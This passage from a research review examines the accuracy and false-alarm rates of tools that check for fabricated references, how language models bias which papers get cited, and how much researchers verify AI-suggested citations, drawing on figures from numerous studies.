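| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 47% |

For four of the five checkers, about half the flags were wrong. HalRef did no better than chance. It flagged 77 of the 104 references and caught 24 of the problematic ones, about as many as 77 references picked at random would have included. It is designed for papers in the layout of one group of computational linguistics conferences, so other layouts may have caused errors.

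Three documents are enough to show that these checkers produce many false alarms, but not to rank the best ones. RefChecker beat CheckIfExist by one reference, and its true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere from about 85% to 99% even if the 33 problematic references were independent. They aren't, because 26 came from one document, and a parser that misreads a document's style will repeat the mistake.

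The 33 problems also included wrong titles, mismatched authors and venues, faulty DOIs and outdated publication details, so the test doesn't measure how well the checkers catch fabrications alone. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, who built RefChecker, use a narrower definition in *Phantom References* (2026). They count only works that do not exist and references whose author lists are substantially wrong, and they ignore differences in venue or year. RefChecker's reports list ordinary warnings as well as suspected fabrications, so its number of false alarms depends on whether a user counts the warnings as flags.

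### Why most flags can be wrong

Nearly a third of the references in that test had problems. Fabricated references are much rarer in published papers, so a checker that works equally well there will have lower precision.

At the 0.27% fabrication rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025, a million references would include 2,700 fabricated ones and 997,300 sound ones. Suppose a checker catches 97% of the fabricated references, as RefChecker did with problematic ones, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, about a tenth of RefChecker's rate. It would raise 2,619 correct flags and 49,865 false alarms, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

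If b is the share of references that are fabricated, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

When fabrications are this rare, a lower false-alarm rate (f) helps far more than a higher sensitivity (s). Raising s from 97% to 100% would find 81 more fabricated references but barely change precision. The table varies f and keeps s at 97% and b at 0.27%. The last column assumes that false alarms are independent.

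| False-alarm rate | Flags per million references | Flags that are right | Sound lists of 40 references with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 501,000 | 0.5% | nearly all |
| 5% | 52,500 | 5% | 87% |
| 1% | 12,600 | 21% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 3,600 | 72% | 4% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an author with 40 references can expect about two wrong flags. Looking up two titles takes a few minutes, so the check is worthwhile even though both papers probably exist. A flag is more likely to be right if the references came from a chatbot. Without search, GPT-5.5 fabricated 14.5% of its references in the biomedical test, or about six in a list of 40. The same checker would raise about seven flags on such a list, and three-quarters of them would be right.

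A publisher screening 5,000 papers with 40 references each would get about 10,500 flags, about 520 of them correct. The *GhostCite* team of 16 people took about a month to check 2,530 flags, so a team of that size would need about four months. Most papers with no fabricated references would still receive a flag, so the publisher couldn't reasonably reject a paper because of one. Sending the flags to the authors would be more practical, because they would have only about two per paper to check and should know where their references came from.

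Real audits have had similarly low precision. In *Testing Our Foundations*, only about 6% of the suspicious references were fabricated. Most of the others were metadata mismatches, valid variants or ordinary irregularities, some of which an author would still want to correct.

### What causes false alarms

Parsing errors can make real references look fabricated. In January 2026, an audit of 50 survey papers on language models reported that 17% of their citations led to no existing work, a figure its author has since withdrawn. In November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) repeated the audit using the papers' typesetting source files, which contain the reference lists as plain text. The fabrication rate fell to 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references.

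None of the 939 citations in the original 17% was fabricated. The new audit automatically verified 652 of them as real works. Another 208 matched no reference and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines. In some PDFs, the space after a DOI was lost, so the program looked up the DOI with the next word attached. The program extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

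Incomplete databases cause false alarms even when the parser works. Of the 326 references that the new audit left for İlter to review by hand, 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports or similar documents, and 19 were real works that the databases did not list. Many older books have no DOI, and a work in another language may appear in a database only under its original title.

People can also mistake a real reference for a false one. *GhostCite* lists "Reduction of a Game with Complete Memory to a Matrix Game", which seven papers cite, as an invalid reference. It is almost certainly a real paper that the Soviet mathematician I. V. Romanovskii published in Russian in 1962, and game theorists cite it under that English title.

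A paper can also be cited under different titles. Authors sometimes rename a preprint when they revise it, and arXiv's lookup service returns only the latest title. İlter therefore also compared each reference with the title of the first version. In other cases, the citing author shortens the title. *GhostCite* gives the example of a paper cited as "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". Its published title is more than three times as long and spells out both abbreviations. The paper exists, but a character-based similarity score for the two titles would be far below 0.9.

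### How fabricated references pass

Nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter found were chimeras, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One gave the correct arXiv number for "Self-Refine", a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, but invented the author list and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A checker that looked up only the number would find a real paper on the right subject and accept the reference.

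Comparing authors should expose such references. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested this with a checker that searches Semantic Scholar and scores each candidate from 0 to 100:

score = 0.60 × title match + 0.25 × author match + 0.15 × journal match

The checker classes a reference as verified if it scores 80 or more, partly supported if it scores 60 to 79, and probably fabricated if it scores lower. The team ran it on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. It classed 66 as probably fabricated, 28 as partly supported and 6 as verified. The average title match was 62, but the average author match was only 8, so the checker caught most of the fabrications by their author names.

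The six misses show a flaw in the scoring rule. When the checker can't extract a field, it uses the title match score instead. A fabricated reference with a real paper's title, one correct author out of three and no journal therefore scores 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3, which counts as verified. Two of the six had this score. In two others, the checker extracted no authors, so a convincing title counted twice.

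Comparing authors also depends on finding the right paper. The comparison flagged only two of İlter's nine chimeras. For five others, the search didn't find the real paper because the title had been altered. The remaining two passed the comparison as variants of a real title.

Fabricated works that already have a Google Scholar entry can pass software checks too. *GhostCite* describes one such work, a supposed paper on detecting malicious changes to computer chips. The volume and page numbers in the reference do not match the journal's records for that year, and the paper is not in the journal's archive.

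### Asking a language model

An author might ask a chatbot whether a reference is real. *GhostCite* tested 13 models, with web search switched on, on 100 references from its audit, half of them valid. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting almost everything. It identified all 50 invalid references but accepted only 6 of the 50 valid ones.

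The models scored below chance, which suggests that the references were misleading as well as difficult. All 100 came from the set that people had checked by hand, so the valid ones may have included obscure papers that the software had failed to find. Some of the invalid ones gave slightly wrong titles for well-known papers, so a model could easily recognise the paper and accept the reference. The team also ran search through an outside service, which may not have given the models all the tools they have in their own apps.

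*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested newer models without search on 1,119 computer science references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the false references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the valid ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% but wrongly flagged 70.2% of the valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5.0% but missed more than half of the false references. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the models stayed in nearly the same order.

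The models made the most errors on recent papers, probably because these papers were not in their training data. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. The two newest Claude models in the test showed no such rise.

In this test, Sonnet 4.6 caught 99.0% of the false references when it could look references up with a checking program, but its false-alarm rate rose to 43.1%, from 12.7% in an earlier run. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to flag a reference as soon as one database has no match. Since every database lacks some real papers, each lookup gives the model another chance to flag a real reference. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when every database lacks it or a record contradicts it.

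Kim and colleagues follow this advice in their own system. A program without a language model settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to Sonnet 4.6. The system caught 99.0% of the false references, with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. They treat this as the best result to expect, because they developed the program alongside the test.

### Newer systems

Most newer checkers also use a language model only to compare a reference with the records found by a search. In *CiteAudit*, one model reads the PDF and another evaluates the evidence, first from a Google search and then, if necessary, from Google Scholar and publishers' pages. The researchers compared this system with other checkers on two sets of references. The false references in the first set were real ones that software had altered, while those in the second came from actual manuscripts.

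| Checker | Altered references: caught | Altered references: false alarms | Manuscripts: caught | Manuscripts: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

*CiteAudit* argues that the altered references are a good substitute for real errors because GPTZero caught the same share of both. But that comparison leaves out correct references, which both GPTZero and GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged more often in real manuscripts. GPTZero's false-alarm rate nearly tripled, and GPT-5.2's rose from zero to almost half. Developers should therefore measure a checker's false alarms on real reference lists.

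About 14% of the references in the manuscripts were false, and 75% of the CiteAudit system's flags were right. With the same error rates and a fabrication rate of 0.27%, only about 5% of its flags would be right. The system keeps a store of verified references and immediately accepts any new reference that is similar enough to one of them. This saves time but could let through a copy with one wrong co-author.

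*CiteCheck* uses a language model to score the match between a reference and the closest record from 0 to 10, then converts the score into one of its three verdicts. If an identifier leads to a paper with a very different title, a second model reviews the case. The system gave the right verdict for 88.9% of the physics references in its test, 5.7 percentage points more than the best chatbot. However, 85% of the references in the full collection were on arXiv, which makes them unusually easy to look up.

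RefLens has no comparable accuracy figures, and Lee and colleagues leave broader accuracy testing to future work. The program tries to download each cited paper but does not bypass paywalls, so a failed download is weak evidence that the paper doesn't exist.

In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) added a third verdict, "potential", for references that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts, such as one that lists an author as Kate when the database has Katherine. Their checker, CiteTracer, flagged 796 of 807 references that the organisers of the ICLR 2026 conference had identified as fabricated, and classed the other 11 as "potential". The set contained no sound references, so the test could not measure false alarms.

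A second test, which used 2,450 computer science references, did include sound ones. The team had altered some of the references, usually in a single field. CiteTracer caught 99.8% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the sound ones as hallucinated. GPT-5.5 caught 96.7% and wrongly flagged 5.9%. It did far better than the models in *GhostCite*'s test, although the references were different. Hallucinator caught only 24.5%, compared with 88% in Badalova and Mayr's test, because it bases its result on the title and authors, and many of the altered references had errors in other fields.

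All these results came from BibTeX files, in which every field has a label. When CiteTracer read nearly the same references from a PDF, the share of sound references it flagged as hallucinated doubled to 6.8%. An author who has the BibTeX file can avoid many false alarms by checking it instead of the PDF.

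## Do citation tools change who gets cited?

If a citation tool sends many authors to the same few papers, equally good work gets less attention, even when every reference is real, accurate and supports the claim it is cited for. In tests, language models favour famous papers more strongly than human authors do. The evidence from published papers is weaker and mixed.

Authors already favour well-known work. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price described how papers with many citations attract more of them, which researchers often call the Matthew effect. Copying from other papers' reference lists has a similar result, because a paper that appears on many lists has more chances of being copied. Citation tools could strengthen or weaken this tendency.

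### How a tool could concentrate citations

Language models recall often-cited papers best, so they tend to name those papers when they generate references without searching. A search tool can add to this effect by ranking results by citation count. Authors may then take the first suggestion that fits.

Suppose 100 authors each need one source for the same claim, and five papers would serve equally well. Without a tool, the authors cite them 30, 20, 20, 20 and 10 times. Suppose instead that a tool always lists the most-cited paper first, half the authors cite that paper, and the other half choose as before. The leading paper gets 50 + 15 = 65 citations, and the others get 10, 10, 10 and 5. Its lead has grown, so the tool will keep listing it first.

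The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) puts a number on this. It is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of the citations:

HHI = (share of paper 1)² + (share of paper 2)² + …

| | Citations to the five papers | HHI | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 30, 20, 20, 20, 10 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| With the tool | 65, 10, 10, 10, 5 | 0.455 | 2.2 |

With five papers, the index ranges from 0.20, if all are cited equally, to 1, if one paper gets every citation. The last column gives the number of equally cited papers that would produce the same index. The tool reduced this number from 4.5 to 2.2.

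An evaluation also needs a baseline for chance, because small samples are uneven by luck. If ten authors each chose one of the five papers at random, the index would average 0.28, not 0.20. The index can't show which papers gained or whether they deserved to, so most studies also compare the papers' characteristics.

### What models suggest from memory

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on 166 machine learning papers that appeared after its training cutoff. They gave the model each paper's authors, abstract and introduction, with the citations replaced by anonymous markers, and asked it to suggest a reference for each marker. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, giving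 GPT-4o the abstract and bibliographic details of 10,000 papers from all fields. They asked for as many references as each paper had cited, 274,951 in total. Neither model could search.

| Suggested references compared with the authors' own | Machine learning, GPT-4 | All fields, GPT-4o (real references only) |
|---|---|---|
| Citation count | Median 1,326 higher (real references only) | Median higher in every field |
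| Age | Somewhat older | Same median year |
| Title length | Median 58 characters, against 62 | Shorter |
| Number of authors | Median 2, against 3 | Mostly 1–3, against 2–6 |

More than 60% of the existing papers GPT-4o suggested were among the most cited 1% of papers in their field and year, over twice the share in the authors' own reference lists. The model also favoured prestigious journals.

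Leaving out the fabricated references could explain part of this gap, because the remaining suggestions are mostly famous papers. Only about 43% of GPT-4o's references matched a real work. To test this explanation, Algaba and colleagues compared the real suggestions for each paper with an equal number of the most-cited works on that paper's reference list. The suggestions still had more citations. In the machine learning experiment, the gap also remained after the team allowed for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue.

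Replacing fabricated references does not remove the skew either. Algaba and colleagues told GPT-4 which references did not exist and asked for replacements. The share of real references rose from about 64% to 87%, but the new references had much the same characteristics as the old ones.

Of the real references GPT-4o suggested, 28.7% recurred for different papers. Human reference lists also overlap, so we would need the same figure for them to tell whether GPT-4o concentrates citations more than people do. The suggestions were on topic, with titles about as similar to each paper's title and abstract as the titles of the references its authors chose, but only 8.8% appeared on the authors' list.

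Newer models show a similar preference. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed about 64,000 citing sentences from 1,746 language-processing papers published in 2025 and had six models, including GPT-5.1, write replacements with references. They gave the models the sentences on either side and the paper's title, but not its authors. The models' references typically had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those humans chose for the same kind of citation.

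The gap in citation counts was much smaller for citations that criticise a paper or contrast it with the author's own work, and two models chose less-cited papers than people did. But the papers the models chose for these citations were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those people chose. Old references do the most harm here, because an author who compares a new method with its rivals needs recent work. These citations also made up 11–17% of the models' total, compared with 19% for the human authors. Giving GPT-5.1 web search barely changed how critical its citations were.

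Between 7% and 10% of the human citations went to the paper's own authors or to people they had published with, compared with 0.5–1.6% of the models' citations. This is partly a result of the design, since models that aren't given the authors' names can't deliberately favor them or their colleagues. However, GPT-4o also cited the authors' own work less often in the 10,000-paper experiment, where the prompt named them. A lower rate is not always better, because many papers build directly on their authors' earlier results.

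### Choosing among papers the model can see

Two experiments suggest that the skew persists even when a model uses search and only has to choose among the papers it finds, rather than cite from memory.

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them recommend one paper from a set. Each paper's title and abstract stayed the same while the prestige of its authors and venue and its citation count changed. These changes shifted the recommendations substantially, by amounts that varied between models. Telling the models to ignore prestige only partly helped. It reduced mentions of prestige in their explanations much faster than it reduced the effect on their choices, so an author can't rely on a model's explanation to detect the bias.

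Hiding the signs of prestige is not a complete solution. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts, replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the years, and hid the venues and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then wrote short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model saw a random 30 of the papers and could cite at most ten.

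The models gave the 12 most-cited papers between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, compared with 15.6% for random choices. The HHI, a measure of concentration, was 0.0120 to 0.0157 for the models, equivalent to 64 to 83 equally cited papers, and 0.0091 for random choices, equivalent to about 110. The models also largely agreed on which papers to favour, preferring work on core methods and theory to applied work. Using several companies' models would therefore remove only part of the excess overlap between reference lists. The best mixture of the eleven models kept about 55% of the average model's excess.

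Eight experts completed 53 of the same tasks, though one of them did 41, and their combined choices were about as spread out as random ones. This doesn't prove that the experts chose better, since some papers may deserve more citations than others. The tasks asked for a general piece on a topic, so many papers would fit, whereas a sentence with a specific claim leaves much less room for a model's preferences. The limit of ten also mattered, because without it the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism.

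### Which scientists get the credit

In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for profiles of 100,000 physicists and checked the research areas, affiliations and collaborators in the answers. The models were more likely to recognise highly cited physicists. Among physicists with similar citation records, output and career stage, all three models recognised men more often than women, while Wikipedia's coverage showed no significant gender gap. The models also recognised researchers in North America, Oceania and western Europe more often than those in Asia, Africa and South America.

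People with a Wikipedia page were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to be recognised. To test whether the page itself caused this, Liu and colleagues studied 53 physicists whose pages appeared between the training cutoffs of two Claude models. The newer model was 27 points more likely to recognise them than comparable physicists. The sample is small, and a new page may follow a prize or news coverage that also adds to the training text.

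The evidence on gender in suggested references is mixed, and a model that recognises a scientist won't necessarily cite them. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, found that models asked to recommend scholars reproduced the existing male majority and under-represented Asian scientists. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), an earlier study by Tian and colleagues found that gender and country biases were weaker in models' suggested references than in real citations, or even slightly corrected. The preference for highly cited researchers is more consistent, though Kalhor (2025) found more balanced results in clinical medicine and parts of Africa when models recalled scientists' co-authors.

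In their audit of published references, Zhao and colleagues examined who was named in the fabricated ones. They linked author names in the references of arXiv papers to real researchers, accepting a link only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's work. Names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely to match anyone. The researchers they did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in real references from the same month and field. The share with male names was 6.4 percentage points higher, which implies a rise from about 84% to 91%. Fabricated references also listed fewer authors, as did the suggestions in the experiments.

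Citations to nonexistent papers bring researchers little credit, because careful databases don't count them. The real references that language models suggest could affect credit much more. Zhao and colleagues therefore took papers that contained unmatched references and compared their valid references with those in other papers from the same month and subfield that had equally long reference lists. The valid references in the affected papers also favoured more productive and more highly cited authors.

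This second result is only suggestive, as the team says, because nobody knows which of the valid references came from a language model. The affected papers also tended to have less experienced authors, who may rely on famous papers because they don't yet know the others. Matching papers by date, subfield and reference list length does not rule this out.

### What has happened to published citations

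Comparing the same authors before and after they start using language models avoids much of that problem. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 101.6 million citations from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN preprints. They used the wording of abstracts to estimate when an author had adopted a language model, then compared how adopters' and non-adopters' citations changed. Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and their references were about 0.38 years newer. The works they cited had 2.3% fewer citations, so there was no sign of a shift towards famous papers.

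The same team, which shares four authors with the Zhao audit, also studied what people read. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. After that, compared with visitors from Google, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often and read slightly newer papers with fewer citations.

These results are better evidence about everyday use than experiments in which a model works from memory, because authors could search and reject suggestions. But they are correlational, and some adopters may have used a model only to polish their sentences. The data end in June 2024, before research agents became available. The averages could also hide a small group of authors who accept whatever a model suggests.

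*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) likewise found that papers written with a language model's help cited more references, on a wider range of topics. It warns that a broader search does not guarantee a better selection, since some of the extra references may be only loosely related to the argument.

A better-known study seems to show the opposite. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in January 2026, analysed 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another.

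This is weak evidence about citation tools, because the study is about AI as a research method, such as a neural network that analyses images, and most of its data predate chatbots. Hao and colleagues found that the narrowing was related to the availability of data, which attracts AI research to some topics more than others. They also report that citations were more unequal among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 against 0.690 (0 means that all papers have equal numbers, and values near 1 mean that a few have nearly all). But that figure measures the citations AI papers receive, not the ones in their reference lists.

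Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for a more general narrowing in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics barely changed in mathematics and physics. It shrank in computer science, but that trend began years before ChatGPT. An apparent narrowing in biomedicine after 2022 came largely from standard passages about licences, data and authors' contributions, which made papers on different subjects look alike.

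The average number of references per paper rose in all five disciplines, and the growth seemed to speed up recently in the health and life sciences. Bekkerman and colleagues suggest that biomedical researchers have begun using language models for literature reviews, but they did not test this. Longer lists could bring neglected papers to readers' attention or give famous papers more citations, and we can't tell which from the number of references alone.

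## Do writers gain from these tools, and do they check the output?

Tests of citation tools usually assess only the output. The effect on the finished paper also depends on the author, who can reject a bad suggestion, look up a doubtful one or paste in the whole list. The evidence on this is limited. Two small comparisons of review writing with and without AI gave conflicting results on whether it saves time, and in a randomised experiment people checked the sources for only about one chatbot answer in ten.

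### Time saved

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares two reviews of how the spread of new technology affects UK growth and productivity, each done by a junior researcher at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation. Both researchers had about two years in the job and worked from the same briefing and selection criteria. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two literature search tools, Elicit and Consensus.

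| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted review took 23% less time overall. The saving was 36% before revisions, but the government departments that received the two drafts thought the AI-assisted one was weaker, and it needed more work. Timing a single stage can therefore exaggerate the saving on a whole review. This is a concern for *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?*, which gathered 56 studies of time or workload saved on a specific part of a review.

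Each condition had one researcher, so the difference could also come from the researchers themselves. The same problem affects *The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article*, which found the opposite. A review of COVID-19's effects on bones and muscles took 114.66 hours without AI and 219.09 hours with ChatGPT 4.0. But the first author of the unaided version was a senior postdoctoral researcher with several first-author papers, while the first author of the AI-assisted version was a medical student with one such paper.

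That article was part of a three-topic project, which *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Scientific Review Articles* summarises. *Use of AI Language Engine ChatGPT 4.0 to Write a Scientific Review* explains the three ways of writing a first draft. A person wrote one draft, ChatGPT wrote another in response to a person's queries, and ChatGPT wrote the third from the text of references that a person had already gathered. The third method can't show whether AI helps an author find papers, because a person had found them.

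The project found one possible benefit, in outlining. Of the eight articles that went to peer review, six came back with fairly minor revisions. The other two needed extensive reorganisation, and both followed an outline that a person had written. Reviewers found the order of that outline more confusing than that of ChatGPT's outline on the same topic. However, this comparison covers only one topic and has little to do with citations.

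Users tend to report larger gains than these comparisons can confirm. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for literature reviews, 66.7% of participants said the system significantly reduced the time they needed to understand documents, and 4.8% said it took the same time or more. Compared with their usual methods, 71.4% found it more efficient and 11.1% less efficient. These figures are participants' impressions rather than measured times. Participants also asked for clearer links between the system's output and the papers behind it, which they would need to check its claims.

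Avis (2026) tested chatbots, research assistants and systematic review tools on 19 pieces of work for a programme that supplies evidence to development and diplomacy officials. The tools were promising in the early stages of research but of limited use on complex questions. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies that used language models for systematic reviews in health research. The review rated the results as promising in 54% of the studies, neutral in 24% and not promising in 22%.

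### Papers the author would have missed

Egan and colleagues also compared the two reviews' reference lists. The unaided researcher chose 20 studies and the AI-assisted one chose 22, but only four were on both lists.

The AI-assisted researcher found 18 papers that the unaided researcher did not, but AI was not necessarily the reason for all of them. Two unaided researchers would also have chosen different papers, and the study had no second unaided researcher to show how different. Part of the difference came from the search tools. When the team put the same question to Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no papers in common. The AI-assisted researcher also considered fewer candidates, 35 compared with 77. Nothing in the study shows that the AI-assisted list was better.

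The Spanish plume test gives a little more evidence on whether writers gain, because a tool could have found articles that the human reviewers had missed. Without a library login, four of the five tools reported 104 results between them, counting duplicates, and every one was already among the reviewers' 102 articles. The fifth, Gemini, didn't name all its results. The reviewers had searched four sources systematically for one exact phrase, so they had probably left little for the tools to find. An author citing from memory in an unfamiliar field may gain much more.

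### Newcomers, second-language writers and errors caught early

*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* argues that language models particularly benefit non-native English speakers, because more than 80% of indexed scientific journals publish in English. It describes improvements in grammar, sentence structure and clarity. These benefits are plausible, but writers could get them without using the tool to choose references.

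Newcomers to a field might gain more from suggested papers than experts, since they know fewer papers. They are also less likely to notice that a suggested paper is unsuitable or doesn't exist. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, fabricated references were more common in papers by authors who had published little. This pattern is a reason to measure the benefit and the errors in the same people, though it does not show that the tools harm newcomers.

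Reference checkers could help authors catch errors before submission. Their accuracy scores measure how many false references the software flags, not how many the author then corrects. To measure the benefit, a researcher would have to compare an author's reference list before and after the check, count the errors corrected and the sound references wrongly deleted, and record the time lost to false alarms.

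### OpenScholar against expert writers

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that scientists value a citation tool's output. Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers answered 108 questions about the literature in computer science, physics and biomedicine, spending about an hour on each. Sixteen experts, including these 12, then compared the answers with those from three systems. Nobody judged an answer to their own question.

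| System | Judges preferred the system | Tie | Judges preferred the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar with its own small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

The University of Washington reported the same preference figures when it announced the published version. Since GPT-4o did much worse without OpenScholar's paper search, the judges were not just rewarding fluent writing.

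Asai and colleagues read 59 of the judges' written explanations for preferring one answer to another. Coverage was the most common reason, at 29%, followed by relevance (23%) and organisation (12%). Only 9% of the explanations gave citations as a key factor. Some judges complained that the systems cited outdated papers, or less relevant papers instead of the most representative ones.

OpenScholar's answers were also 2 to 2.4 times as long as the experts', which could make them seem more thorough. For 50 of the questions, the team therefore had GPT-4o shorten its OpenScholar answers to about 333 words, close to the experts' average. Judges preferred the short version or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers, so length alone does not explain the result.

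The judges spent an average of five minutes on each comparison. Reading an expert's answer of some 330 words and an OpenScholar answer of around 800 would take most of that time, leaving little to open the cited papers. Their preferences show which answer looked more useful to a specialist, but are much weaker evidence of whether its citations were right. The usefulness ratings also seem to have depended on which other answer the judges saw. They rated the experts' answers as useful about 84% of the time next to GPT-4o's, but only about 58% of the time next to those from OpenScholar with GPT-4o.

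The experiment also compared a tool working alone with an expert working alone. No expert in it used the tool, so the results don't show whether experts do better with OpenScholar than without it, which an author needs to know when deciding whether to use it.

### What researchers say they check

*GhostCite* surveyed researchers about their habits through social media and emails to 300 committee members and authors from leading conferences. It excluded three of the 97 respondents because they had contradicted themselves. Most of the remaining 94 worked in AI or computer security.

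Of the 86 people who answered the question about AI, 75 (87.2%) used it for research, but 35 of those 75 did not use it for any citation task. All but one of the 75 used it to polish text, 23 used it to recommend papers on a topic, and 15 used it to supply a citation where a sentence needed one.

A chatbot can introduce a false reference even when it is used only to polish a text. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit in *The Lancet*, says in an interview in 林's *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026) that he used one to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that such tools invent references, so he checked every citation. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor queried a reference to a work that did not exist. The chatbot had added it, and Topaz's checks had missed it. He does not say when it was added, but a check made before the last round of polishing would not have caught anything added later.

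Of the 75 AI users in the survey, 65 (86.7%) said they always verify a reference from an AI tool, even one that looks perfect. Of all 94 respondents, 39 (41.5%) had at some time pasted a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking it, although only 13 did so often. *GhostCite* suggests that people may have exaggerated their diligence. That is likely, but the two answers are compatible, because someone could confirm in Google Scholar that a paper exists and then copy its entry without checking the page numbers.

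Fewer people said they checked whether the source supported their sentence. Of the 84 who answered, 48 (57.1%) said they always checked, and 16 said they checked rarely or only for critical claims. Thirteen of the 75 AI users had cited a paper that an AI tool suggested without reading it in full.

The finding that 76.7% of reviewers do not check references thoroughly comes from only 30 people. Seven checked the references carefully, 18 skimmed them and five did not look. Twenty-eight aimed to find important work that the authors had left out, but only 10 aimed to check that the cited papers existed. A fabricated reference on the right subject could reassure a reviewer who was looking for missing work.

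*GhostCite* also states that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates. The questionnaire cannot support this, because none of its 40 questions involved writing references or counting errors in participants' papers.

### What people do with a cited answer

Observed behaviour is better evidence than a survey. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 303 people recruited online in March 2024. Each participant asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own choice and rated how much they trusted the answers, which were at most three sentences long. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search had found for that answer, while others saw citations to random pages from earlier participants'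 questions.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though random citations produced less trust than relevant ones. Five citations produced no more trust than one.

In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 58% of participants never did it. Even these figures overstate how much they verified, since an address doesn't show what a page says. People who checked trusted the answers less, but the study did not assign anyone to check, so it is unclear whether checking lowered trust or people who already distrusted the answers checked more.

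The participants were not scientists writing under their own names, who have more to lose from a false reference. Logs from real research tools come closer to that situation. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 250,000 queries that users sent to Asta, Ai2's AI research assistant, between February and August 2025.

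Asta has one tool that writes reports and another that lists papers. In the reports, users can click a citation to see the supporting excerpt, and the rate at which they did this rose by 27% between their first and fourth queries. In the lists, clicks through to a paper's own page fell by 24% over the same period. Haddad and colleagues think that experienced users find enough information in the list itself. That may be enough for someone deciding what to read, but an author who cites a paper after reading only its summary has not checked the evidence.

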